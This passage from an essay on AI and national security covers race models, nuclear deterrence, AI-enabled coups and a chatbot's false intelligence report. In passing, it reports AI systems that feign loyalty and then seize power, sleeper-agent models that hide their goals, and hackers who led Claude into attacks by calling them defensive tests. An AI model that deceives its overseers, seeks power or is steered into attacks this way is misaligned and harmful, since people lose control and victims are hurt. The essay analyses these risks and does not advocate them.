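By the same arithmetic, a six-month lead would equal about five years of ordinary progress, which is useful in a war but much smaller than the gap in 1991. Aschenbrenner thinks even a few months could be decisive if AI systems were improving themselves very quickly. The leader might then have clearly superhuman systems while its rival had roughly human-level ones.

Mitre (2025), who also works at RAND, made a more cautious case to a US Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. He asked senators to imagine a laboratory announcing that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as today's top 1%. A state with AI like that might manage a "splendid first cyber strike", which would destroy an enemy's ability to hack back. That would be a large advantage, but the enemy might still have missiles. Mitre added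 that in past military innovations, adopting a technology well mattered more than inventing it first.

Stokes makes a similar argument in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), which describes how the United States or China might gain or lose influence as AGI arrives. In his framework, building AGI is not enough to make a country dominant.

The advantage might also be economic. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models a leading economy and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, AI use and hardware. In this model, a lead can reinforce itself because better AI is used more widely, developers learn from that use how to improve it, and the profits pay for more hardware. But the follower can copy the leader's technology, and the leader needs time to build new capacity.

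A much simpler version shows why the balance between these forces matters. If feedback widens a gap by 30% a year and copying closes it by 20%, the gap grows by about 10% a year and doubles in a little over seven years. With the two figures swapped, the gap shrinks. Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions. In some, even a modest early lead grew into extreme dominance, and in others it faded. Self-improving AI systems were enough to produce dominance, but dominance could also happen without them.

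Sytsma's model assumes that nobody misuses AI or loses control of it. This is reasonable in a study of economic growth, but much of the disagreement between the strategic and accident views is about whether people would keep control.

### Whether the operators would keep control

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) sorts expert opinion into three doctrines. Under the dominance doctrine, whoever first builds superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage. Under the extinction doctrine, humanity loses control of superintelligence and probably dies out. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much of the work people do now but doesn't change the basic structure of economies and international politics.

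Believers in dominance and believers in extinction both expect very fast progress once AI systems do most AI research, and both think a superintelligence that escaped could defeat any human effort to stop it. They disagree about whether developers will find a reliable way to control such a system in time. So for superintelligence, the choice between the strategic and accident views depends heavily on a technical question about alignment, which no one can answer from knowledge of China or nuclear strategy.

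Successful alignment would reduce the danger of accidents but not the danger of deliberate action, which it might even increase. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that superintelligence exists, that an uncontrolled system has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that the owners of a controlled system have a 20% chance of deliberately causing one.

| Chance that operators keep control | Accident | Deliberate action | Total |
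|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% | 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% | 30% |
| 90% | 0.1 × 0.4 = 4% | 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% | 22% |

In this example, better alignment lowers the total risk, but it also makes deliberate action the main route to catastrophe. If the owners of controlled systems were more dangerous than uncontrolled systems, better alignment would raise the total risk.

Real cases would be messier, because people may use an AI system without knowing whether it is truly obedient. Davidson and colleagues describe a coup that succeeds for a while, until the AI systems behind it, which had only pretended to be loyal, take power for themselves. A comment on *AI-enabled coups*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that anyone attempting such a coup would make a takeover by misaligned AI much easier, because they would have to trust AI systems to seize power on their behalf and could not easily have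 other people monitor the systems.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) makes a related objection to the dominance doctrine. He asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI so powerful that factories, energy, alliances and logistics no longer mattered. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner, whose argument requires an AI that can defeat any army and still take orders. Aschenbrenner accepts that keeping control would be extremely difficult. He wants the United States to have a long lead partly so that it could slow down, perhaps for six months, when its systems were becoming superhuman.

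The break-ins of 2026 also make the premise about control look doubtful. Claude mostly did what testers wanted in ordinary work, and it behaved worst in an unusual situation with conflicting evidence about what was real. An attempt to disarm a nuclear power would be even more unusual, and nobody could rehearse it realistically.

### Nuclear weapons

Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991, which limits the comparison with the Gulf War. Fearon points out that a state able to destroy some of an attacker's cities is dangerous to invade, however good the attacker's army is. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. A lead in AI would change this only if the leading state could destroy nearly all of its enemy's nuclear weapons before launch or stop nearly all of them afterwards.

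Aschenbrenner thinks both are likely to become possible. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines, swarms of drones the size of mice could sabotage missiles, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

Fearon doubts this mainly because thousands of uncertain steps would all have to succeed at once, without any realistic test beforehand. For example, an attacker with an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 100 weapons has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of destroying them all. Even at 99.9% per weapon, the attacker has nearly a one in ten chance of missing at least one.

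A cyberattack could avoid this problem, because disabling the enemy's command system might stop every weapon at once. Fearon answers that the damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. States can also disconnect their command systems from outside networks and give commanders printed tables of random codes. If used properly, these tables would not depend on the kind of mathematics in which Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in December 2026.

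A threatened state could also build decoys, move its submarines into large lakes where enemy ships cannot follow, or smuggle small nuclear bombs into the attacker's country. Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, seems to be partly a response to American missile defences. But these precautions take time, so a state that fell behind suddenly might be vulnerable until it had taken them.

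Nuclear weapons also limit what a leading state could gain through threats. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can outbid the stronger one if it cares more about the outcome, as it probably would if its survival were at stake.

All this makes a decisive advantage over a nuclear power look hard to get. But a government doesn't need a real advantage to cause a catastrophe. A leader with complete military superiority might disarm a rival with few deaths, and whether a catastrophe followed would depend on how that leader ruled. A leader who wrongly believed they had it could start a nuclear war, as happened after the night attack on the missiles. Mueller therefore thinks leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for deterrence than how close anyone really is to AGI. Fearon still considers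 a premeditated strike unlikely, because a leader would seldom see a political gain worth the risk. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first.

### Slow armies and short leads

A new weapon has little value until factories can make it and soldiers know how to use it. Fearon gives the example of an AI system with a brilliant plan for drone swarms. People would still have to make thousands of decisions about production, training and command, and would disagree about many of them. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects AGI to bring military advantages but thinks they are uncertain and easy to overstate. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* (2026), from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes six "theories of victory" for turning a lead in AI into a useful result. Without such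 a theory, winning the race does not guarantee a military or economic benefit.

Slow adoption is a much weaker obstacle to hacking. A military can start using a model that finds flaws in enemy networks without building a factory or retraining an army. Mitre's cyber strike therefore seems more plausible in the near term than Aschenbrenner's robot armies.

Leads over rivals have also been short. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, from July 2025, put China's best models only months behind American ones. In October 2026, the gap in cybersecurity between freely downloadable and closed models was similarly short. These comparisons could understate the real gap, because laboratories may have stronger unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, used unreleased models to find encryption flaws.

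A short gap makes an attack less attractive to the country in front, since its advantage is small. It may also calm the country behind, which can hope to catch up without fighting. Mueller suggests that China's leaders might be content to reach AGI after American companies, stealing what they could and trying to use the technology better. A government with that plan would have no reason to bomb American data centres.

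### Would anyone choose to do it?

The closest historical test is the American nuclear monopoly. After the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, it remained the only nuclear power until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Some people wanted to exploit the monopoly, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic weapons. President Truman did not do so. When Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, Truman supplied the city by air and sent bombers to Britain as a warning.

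This history counts against the idea that a state with a uniquely powerful weapon will inevitably use it to dominate others, but it is weak evidence about what a government would do if it believed it could win with almost no losses. The United States had only about nine bombs in 1946 and about fifty in 1948, and the Soviet army might have overrun western Europe in response to an attack. American leaders may have held back on principle or because they could not have won without heavy losses.

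Governments have been more willing to attack a rival's weapons programme when the rival could not hit back with nuclear weapons. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites. American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, before its first test, but the United States never attacked. China and the United States can now both retaliate, so judging by this record, either would probably hesitate to bomb the other's AI laboratories.

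Such an attack would also be hard to carry out. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher criticising MAIM, argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Each country's leaders would also lack reliable intelligence about the other's progress and have no obvious threshold for when to attack. Quiet sabotage is easier to imagine because the attacker might avoid blame, though Mueller notes that attacks small enough to hide may do less damage.

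Leaders might take greater risks if they expected the first country with AGI to win everything. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises on how the American government should respond to the development of AGI. Participants who believed in a first-mover advantage favoured more aggressive responses, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. People in an exercise risk nothing, so this is only modest evidence of how real officials would act. But it supports the warning in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) that expecting an overwhelming first-mover advantage could drive an all-out race with serious risks for national security.

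Some states already use AI for hostile purposes, mainly in hacking. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI reported that groups linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were using language models for research, translation, fixing code and writing deceptive emails. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware that used a language model to write its commands, and tentatively linked it to a Russian state hacking group.

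In November 2025, Anthropic reported a more ambitious operation. It said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers told Claude that it was doing defensive tests for a security company. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made a few important decisions in each attack.

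If Anthropic identified the attackers correctly, the operation shows that a state will give AI a large part of a hostile task before the technology is fully reliable. The hackers got into only a few of their targets, and Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a secret discovery. But the operation was espionage, which states have always practised because the penalties are usually small. An attack on a power grid would be much more serious, and one on a nuclear command system far more serious still. A government's willingness to spy with AI is therefore weak evidence about whether it would risk losing its own cities.

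### Seizing power at home

There is much better evidence that people will try to seize power in their own countries. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne have counted nearly 500 coup attempts since 1950, of which about half succeeded. Very few took place in rich, long-established democracies. One obstacle to a coup is that its leader needs soldiers to obey, officials to keep the government running, and enough of the population to go to work.

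Davidson and colleagues think advanced AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only one person. The head of an AI company could secretly train a system to be loyal to him, and that system could pass the loyalty on to the next models it helped to build. An army might eventually buy robots that passed every security test but would support him in a coup. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", but only as demonstrations. These models hide their real goals until they get a chance to act on them.

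Someone might also keep the most capable systems for a small group and use them for planning, hacking and designing weapons. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI that the largest AI company will have enough chips by 2030 to perform about 10²³ operations per second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI became as efficient as the brain, the company could run between a million and ten billion human-level workers at once:

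10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁶

10²³ ÷ 10¹³ = 10¹⁰

The plotters might not need to control the whole army. Some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions because they kept other forces from intervening.

There are several reasons for doubt. The plan needs AI systems far more capable than those of April 2025, when Davidson and colleagues described it. Loyal robot soldiers and officials would be useful only after governments had adopted them widely, so slow adoption would give legislatures and courts time to object. Exclusive access would matter most if one project were far ahead, and competition between laboratories makes that less likely. Davidson and colleagues agree that a single leading project would significantly increase the danger, but they think the danger would be serious even with several. They do not say how many leaders would want to seize power, although the history of coups suggests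 that some would.

Alignment would not necessarily prevent a coup either. A system aligned with its owner would help with the owner's coup. One trained to put the law first might refuse, but the owner may have a large say in which kind gets built. Amadori and colleagues warn that a country could win an AI race and then suffer a "snap coup" by whoever controlled the winning system. That could be an engineer or hacker who had added a backdoor, rather than the system's official operator.

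A coup in one country would not usually count as a catastrophe on the scale of a billion deaths. Davidson and colleagues think AI could make it much worse in two ways. AI workers could replace the supporters every dictator now depends on, so the new ruler might be almost impossible to remove. And if the coup happened in the country leading in AI, the coup's leaders might go on to dominate the rest of the world. That would require an advantage over nuclear powers that Fearon doubts anyone could get. Martin also considers a permanent, expanding totalitarian state less plausible than an AI-driven war, because totalitarian states have been rare. A dictatorship confined to one country would need less power, but foreign governments might still be able to bring it down.

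## How rivalry between states makes accidents more likely

A government can make an AI accident more likely by hurrying because a rival is close behind, even if it never uses AI against anyone. Bob Work thought the United States might do this with autonomous weapons. Researchers have built mathematical models of such races. The models can't give a real probability of disaster, since nobody can measure the quantities that go into them, but they show what the danger depends on.

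### A race in which safety costs speed

Most later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams, which could be companies or states, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins, so every precaution slows a team down. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

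A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d*. Once the leader has chosen its safety level *s*, the trailing team can do one of two things. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, so the trailing team can expect *s*(1 − *e*). To overtake, it has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, and it can then expect almost *s* − *d*. It prefers to stay behind if

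*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *d*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*

Safety can't exceed 1, so the most the leader can afford is

*s* = min(1, *d*/*e*)

Armstrong and his co-authors reach the same result, and *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) derives it as a special case of a more general model.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.4 and still win, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If it chose 0.6, the trailing team's expected payoff would be 0.3 from staying behind and almost 0.4 from overtaking, so it would cut its own safety to just under 0.4 and win. The chance of disaster would still be about 60%, but it would come from a different team. If enmity fell to 0.2, the leader could choose complete safety with the same lead and still win.

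| Leader's advantage | Disaster at enmity 0.2 | Disaster at enmity 0.5 | Disaster at enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

These percentages are so high partly because teams in the model can drop every precaution and benefit from each one they drop. Nobody knows how many months or chips a lead of 0.2 would represent. The general pattern, that a short lead over a hated rival is dangerous, is more useful than the exact figures. China's best models have been only months behind American ones, so the real race probably belongs near the top of the table.

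### More teams and more information

To compare whole races, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from a range. The wider the range, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners, and the safer the race. They then vary the number of teams and what the teams know. If capabilities range from 0 to 2 and enmity is at its maximum, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

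| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams to a race usually makes it more dangerous, because the gap between the best two tends to shrink. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins a crowded race.

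"Racing to the Precipice", which models AI development as a race between teams, reports the surprising result that the race can become more dangerous when teams know more about each other's capability and their own. Teams in the model are safest when they know neither, because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would help. When everyone's capability is public, two teams that see they are nearly level both have a strong reason to cut safety.

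That result holds only for some races. In the original model, the state with the highest score always wins, but Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck. They call a race "decisive" if a small lead nearly guarantees victory. Publishing every state's capability raises the danger in highly decisive races but lowers it in others, because states that discover they are far apart compete less.

One historical example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ran from one pound to 44 tons, so extra effort might have achieved nothing, and physicists in rival countries went on publishing important results. By 1942 American officials could forecast fairly well how long the work would take. They spent heavily on it and carried out the first test in 1945, although some of the physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which calculations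 had shown to be very unlikely. The case fits the theory, but the war also grew much more desperate over those years, so it's hard to tell how much of the change came from effort becoming more decisive and how much from greater enmity.

Openness looks better still if rivals can react to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up or stop at any moment, and they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. The risk of disaster grows as the more advanced firm's AI gets further ahead of what people know how to make safe. The firms race when the risk is low, hold back when it is high, and might do either in between. Secrecy makes holding back harder, because a firm that cheats can build up a longer lead before its rival notices. The 2013 model is a poor argument for keeping governments ignorant of each other's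 progress, because it assumes that each team chooses its safety level once and can't respond to anything, whereas governments can.

A trailing state isn't always safer than one that has caught up. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, a trailing state usually waits. But if it is fairly capable and very hostile to the leader, it gambles on a technology it doesn't yet understand, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. Making a dangerous technology somewhat safer can also backfire, since a state that had held back may then use it.

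### When a pause pays

Governments often face a blunter choice than how many precautions to take. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reduce it to two options, racing towards superintelligence or pausing. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. If a pausing state wins, there is none. Four variables determine which option is better:

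- The capability gap is the front-runner's lead over the laggard.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where losing the race costs nothing, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, is measured against a safe win, which is worth 1. At *C* = 4, a catastrophe is four times as bad as a safe win is good.
- Technological uncertainty is doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. In the equations it works like luck, so more of it makes a lead less reliable.

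"Pause" here is closer to careful development than to stopping, because one state still wins in the end even if both pause.

Suppose the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and luck plays a small part (an uncertainty of 0.1). The formulas then give a state these payoffs:

| This state / its rival | *C* = 1 | *C* = 4 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses / pauses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
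| Races / pauses | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| Pauses / races | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |
| Races / races | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |
| Strategic world | Preemption | Trust | Safe Harmony |

At *C* = 1, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so a mutual race is the only stable outcome. Roussel and colleagues call this case Preemption. At *C* = 4, which they call Trust, each state does best by matching its rival, so mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable. At *C* = 10, which they call Safe Harmony, each state does better by pausing, even if its rival races. Under these assumptions, pausing becomes the best reply to a pause once *C* passes about 1.6, and the best choice whatever the rival does once *C* passes about 8.9.

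The fourth world, Subversion, requires one state to be ahead of the other. Suppose the front-runner has a lead of 0.2 and *C* is 2. The front-runner will probably win anyway, so it pauses. This is responsible, but it gives the laggard an opening. The laggard has a 12% chance of winning if it also pauses and a 38% chance if it races, so it races.

A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of a win, the two thresholds for equal states drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. A larger role for luck also lowers them, because cutting corners then gives less of an advantage.

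In the older model, Armstrong and his co-authors measure a rival's victory on a scale from disaster to winning, so enmity, *e*, equals *W*/(1 + *C*). With *W* = 1, a *C* of 1 gives an enmity of 0.5 and a *C* of 4 gives 0.2. Those are the two values in the worked example, where the chance of disaster fell from 60% to zero. So if two governments both come to fear a disaster more, they can make their race safer without liking each other any better.

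Roussel and colleagues think the room for a pause is limited but growing, and cite open letters, polls and new government safety institutes since 2023. These are fair evidence of wider concern, but much weaker evidence of the value of *C* that leaders in Washington and Beijing act on, which is the value that matters in the model. In 2026 American officials restricted two models over hacking fears but also kept promoting faster development.

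### The Manhattan Trap

Aschenbrenner and others want the United States to build superintelligence first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) say they think the case for this needs two assumptions. One is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, even over nuclear powers, and the other is that states understand this, behave rationally and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman don't defend either assumption, but they argue that anyone who accepts both should also expect three dangers from a race.

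The first danger is war between great powers. If superintelligence could neutralise a country's nuclear deterrent, that country would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of such an attack. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no one to race against. It might keep the project secret, but the data centres and their power supply would be hard to hide. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, which would require a race so close that neither side had time to spare for safety. Chinese spying would either erase the American lead or, if it failed, give China more reason to attack.

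The second risk is loss of control. A system that could defeat every army would be a mortal threat to its own makers if they lost control of it. Katzke and Futerman also argue that the makers would be more likely to lose control of such a system. Other countries would keep up with gradual progress, so a decisive lead probably requires a sudden leap in ability. Control methods that worked before the leap might fail after it, and the developers would have very little time to find new ones.

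The third danger is that a race meant to protect liberal democracy might end it. An AI that could overpower China could also overpower Congress, the courts and the American army, and the few people in charge of it would have been working quickly and in secret.

Each step of the argument can be disputed. Fearon's doubts about disarming a nuclear power weaken the case for the first danger, though they also remove much of the reason to race. A leader might expect a sudden leap and still think alignment will be easy, which weakens the case for the second. The argument doesn't apply to people who want to lead in AI for economic reasons, because they never assumed a decisive advantage. It works best against the position it was written to answer, that the United States must race because the winner will dominate the world.

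### A trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma

People who accept these dangers may still think the race is inevitable. They usually see it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman think states are in a trust dilemma instead, where each prefers to hold back as long as the other does too.

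The two games can differ in a single number. The illustrative payoffs below follow theirs, but with the two unequal payoffs switched, because their printed table, read in the usual way, doesn't match their definition.

| Outcome | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 each | 10 each |
| Only one races | 2 for the racer, 0 for the other | 12 for the racer, 0 for the other |
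| Both race | 1 each | 1 each |

In both games, a state that expects its rival to race should race too, because racing earns 1 and holding back earns 0. If it expects the rival to hold back, it should also hold back in the trust dilemma, where that earns 10 and racing alone earns only 2. But racing alone earns 12 in the prisoner's dilemma, so a state can't put much trust in its rival's promise to hold back unless something enforces it.

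A trust dilemma can still end in a race, because each side will hold back only if it believes the other will too. With the payoffs in the table, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an agreement could work even if verification were far from perfect. But that margin depends on the number 10, which they chose for illustration. In the Roussel model with equal states, a state needs to be about 31% confident that its rival will hold back at *C* = 4, and about 79% confident at *C* = 2. Both cases are trust dilemmas, but Washington and Beijing would find the second very hard to escape.

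Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a state would race. The United States believes that if it builds a superintelligence, it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it builds. If it thought that chance was below 10%, it would hold back, even though its estimate of its own risk of losing control would be the same.

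### The wish to win alone

The most direct objection is that leaders may want to win alone even if they trust the other side. In their payoff table, Katzke and Futerman give racing alone only 2 because they expect the winner to face war, loss of control or the end of its own democracy. A leader who expects to escape all three would give it 12.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study, work out when each view is right. Two countries choose between a normal pace and a faster, riskier one. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either of them accelerates, both pay a shared cost *c*. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates still has a chance *x* of coming first, where *x* is less than one half. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

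(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and a trust dilemma, which they call a coordination game, if the shared cost is larger. The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, before it pays the cost. For example, if coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2 and *x* is 0.25, the gain is 0.25 × 8 = 2. A shared cost of 1 makes the race a prisoner's dilemma, and a shared cost of 3 makes it a trust dilemma.

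The dispute is therefore about how large the danger is, or at least how large leaders believe it is. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calculates how likely superintelligence must be to escape control before the race becomes a trust dilemma. The threshold is 10% if losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, and 1% if it would be 99 times as bad. Christiano's estimate of roughly even odds of a takeover within three years is far above both thresholds, but a president who thinks the danger is speculative could still put the chance below them.

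*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion by assuming that states care about having more capable AI than their rivals and give no weight to a shared catastrophe. A race follows automatically from that assumption. The assumption seems too extreme for any government, but the reason behind it is plausible. Defeat by a rival feels more immediate than misalignment, and officials who expect to leave office in four years may well give the later danger too little weight.

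A leader's interests can also differ from the country's. Losing democracy would harm the United States, but a president who wanted to stay in power might welcome it. One commenter on the LessWrong post adds that someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might want it built quickly in order to live almost indefinitely, though the post's author doubts that government leaders think this way yet. Either motive could lead a leader to race even if the country would be better off with both sides holding back.

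### What the models leave out

In almost all of these models, safety work slows development, but in practice some of it improves the product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback came partly out of safety research and made chatbots far more useful. A commenter on *AI arms race*, a discussion of the 2013 paper, argued more generally that developers need some safety for their systems to work in the real world at all.

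If the first half of the safety scale in the model by Armstrong and colleagues also improved performance, no team would ever go below 0.5, and the chance of disaster could never exceed 50%, however intense the rivalry. The danger would come from teams skipping the remaining safety work. Some of that work clearly does make a system less appealing to users. Anthropic's employees preferred the version of Claude Mythos 5 without extra training in limits. A system that hides its real goals might also do excellent work for years, so commercial pressure would do little to expose it.

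The models also treat as given some things that people could change. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists as a limitation that players can't choose how much to invest in safety research, so their choices don't affect how fast they learn to make AI safe. Abraham and her co-authors point out that hasty development might cause small accidents early on, and that the public reaction could slow everybody down. In a version of their model with many rounds, states can hold back because each fears that the other will retaliate later. This threat works best while AGI still seems far away, because more rounds remain in which to retaliate. Cooperation could therefore become harder as AGI gets closer and the systems become more dangerous.

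A more basic problem is that laboratories, rather than states, mostly choose safety levels, and they have commercial reasons to hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing laboratories with no foreign rival. They take 18 months to get from AI that can automate its own engineering to AI that beats the best human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes into research, they take 69 months and the chance is about 4%. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from someone else's scenario, so they aren't forecasts. But the comparison suggests that laboratories could race dangerously even if their governments were on excellent terms.

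Rivalry between states still matters because a common rule needs someone to impose it. In Gan's model, one laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds all three, and a government that binds only its own laboratories faces the same problem with other countries. According to a companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), some domestic limits reduce the leading country's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raise the chance for the world if the other country keeps racing, because they slow the leader at a late stage, when the follower can catch up with very capable systems of its own. A government that believes this has a defensible reason not to restrain its laboratories, even if it has no wish to dominate anyone.

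## How an AI error can lead a state to attack

Rivalry between states can cause AI accidents, and an AI accident can lead a state to use force. This nearly happened in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, when the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East. An intelligence report claiming that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme had circulated in the military. The claim was false and came from an AI chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

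According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command, which runs American commando forces, asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which then circulated. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft took off. Officials then looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered the chatbot's mistake and stopped the operation.

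The whole story comes from four unnamed people. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, two of them described the boarding party and the other two the aircraft. The article also says a special operations analyst found the error, while Schuler says officials did. CNN could not find out what the ship was actually carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that CNN did not report where the ship was going.

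One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". That is one person's opinion, and an earlier case suggests some caution. In 1993 American officials accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship spent weeks at sea under American surveillance before an inspection in Saudi Arabia found no such chemicals. China was furious, but there was no war. However, the two governments had weeks to argue before the inspection, while in 2026 the aircraft were already in the air.

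The chatbot misidentified the cargo by accident, but the boarding would have been deliberate. Commanders would have sent armed people onto a Chinese ship knowing that China might respond with force, and their decision would have been defensible if the report had been true. The chatbot had no goals of its own and controlled no weapons, but its mistake could have led to the boarding because it was plausible and people believed it.

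### Inadvertent escalation

Inadvertent escalation occurs when a conflict grows through error or misreading, though neither side wanted it to. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) gives an example from the Cold War. In a conventional war with the Soviet Union, NATO would have hunted submarines in the Norwegian and Barents Seas. It might have unintentionally endangered Soviet nuclear forces there, and Soviet leaders might have felt pressure to use their nuclear weapons before losing them.

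Baum and his co-authors divide nuclear wars by what the state that fires first believes. In an intentional first strike, its leaders know that no nuclear attack has begun but fire because of some other threat, perhaps after inadvertent escalation. In the other kind, leaders wrongly believe that a nuclear attack is under way and fire in what they think is retaliation. This nearly happened in 1995, when a Norwegian scientific rocket looked to Russia like an incoming missile. Analysts often call this second kind "inadvertent war", a term that is easy to confuse with inadvertent escalation.

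The model adds the two kinds together:

Yearly rate of nuclear war = *T* × *p* + *F* × *q*

*T* is the yearly rate of threatening events, such as crises and conventional wars, and *p* is the chance that one of them leads to an intentional first strike. *F* is the yearly rate of false beliefs that a nuclear attack has begun, and *q* is the chance that such a belief leads to a launch. All four tend to rise when tension is high. If each doubled, the rate of nuclear war would quadruple.

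A clash over the Chinese ship would have added to *T*, since no American commander thought a nuclear attack had begun. It would still have been several steps from nuclear war. Baum and colleagues collected 60 historical incidents that might have led to nuclear war, but they didn't estimate any of the four quantities because experts disagree about how close those incidents came to it.

### The moonrise of 1960

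In 1960, American early warning systems indicated with "99.9% certainty" that the Soviet Union had launched long-range missiles, according to the research organisation Rethink Priorities. A new radar in Greenland had picked up the rising Moon. Officers worked this out after no other warning system confirmed the attack. They also knew that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was visiting the United Nations in New York, which made a Soviet attack on the United States unlikely that day.

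The other warning systems were a useful check because they didn't share the radar's fault. Knowing where Khrushchev was helped for the same reason, since that information didn't come from radar. The 99.9% figure was no help because it came from the faulty equipment.

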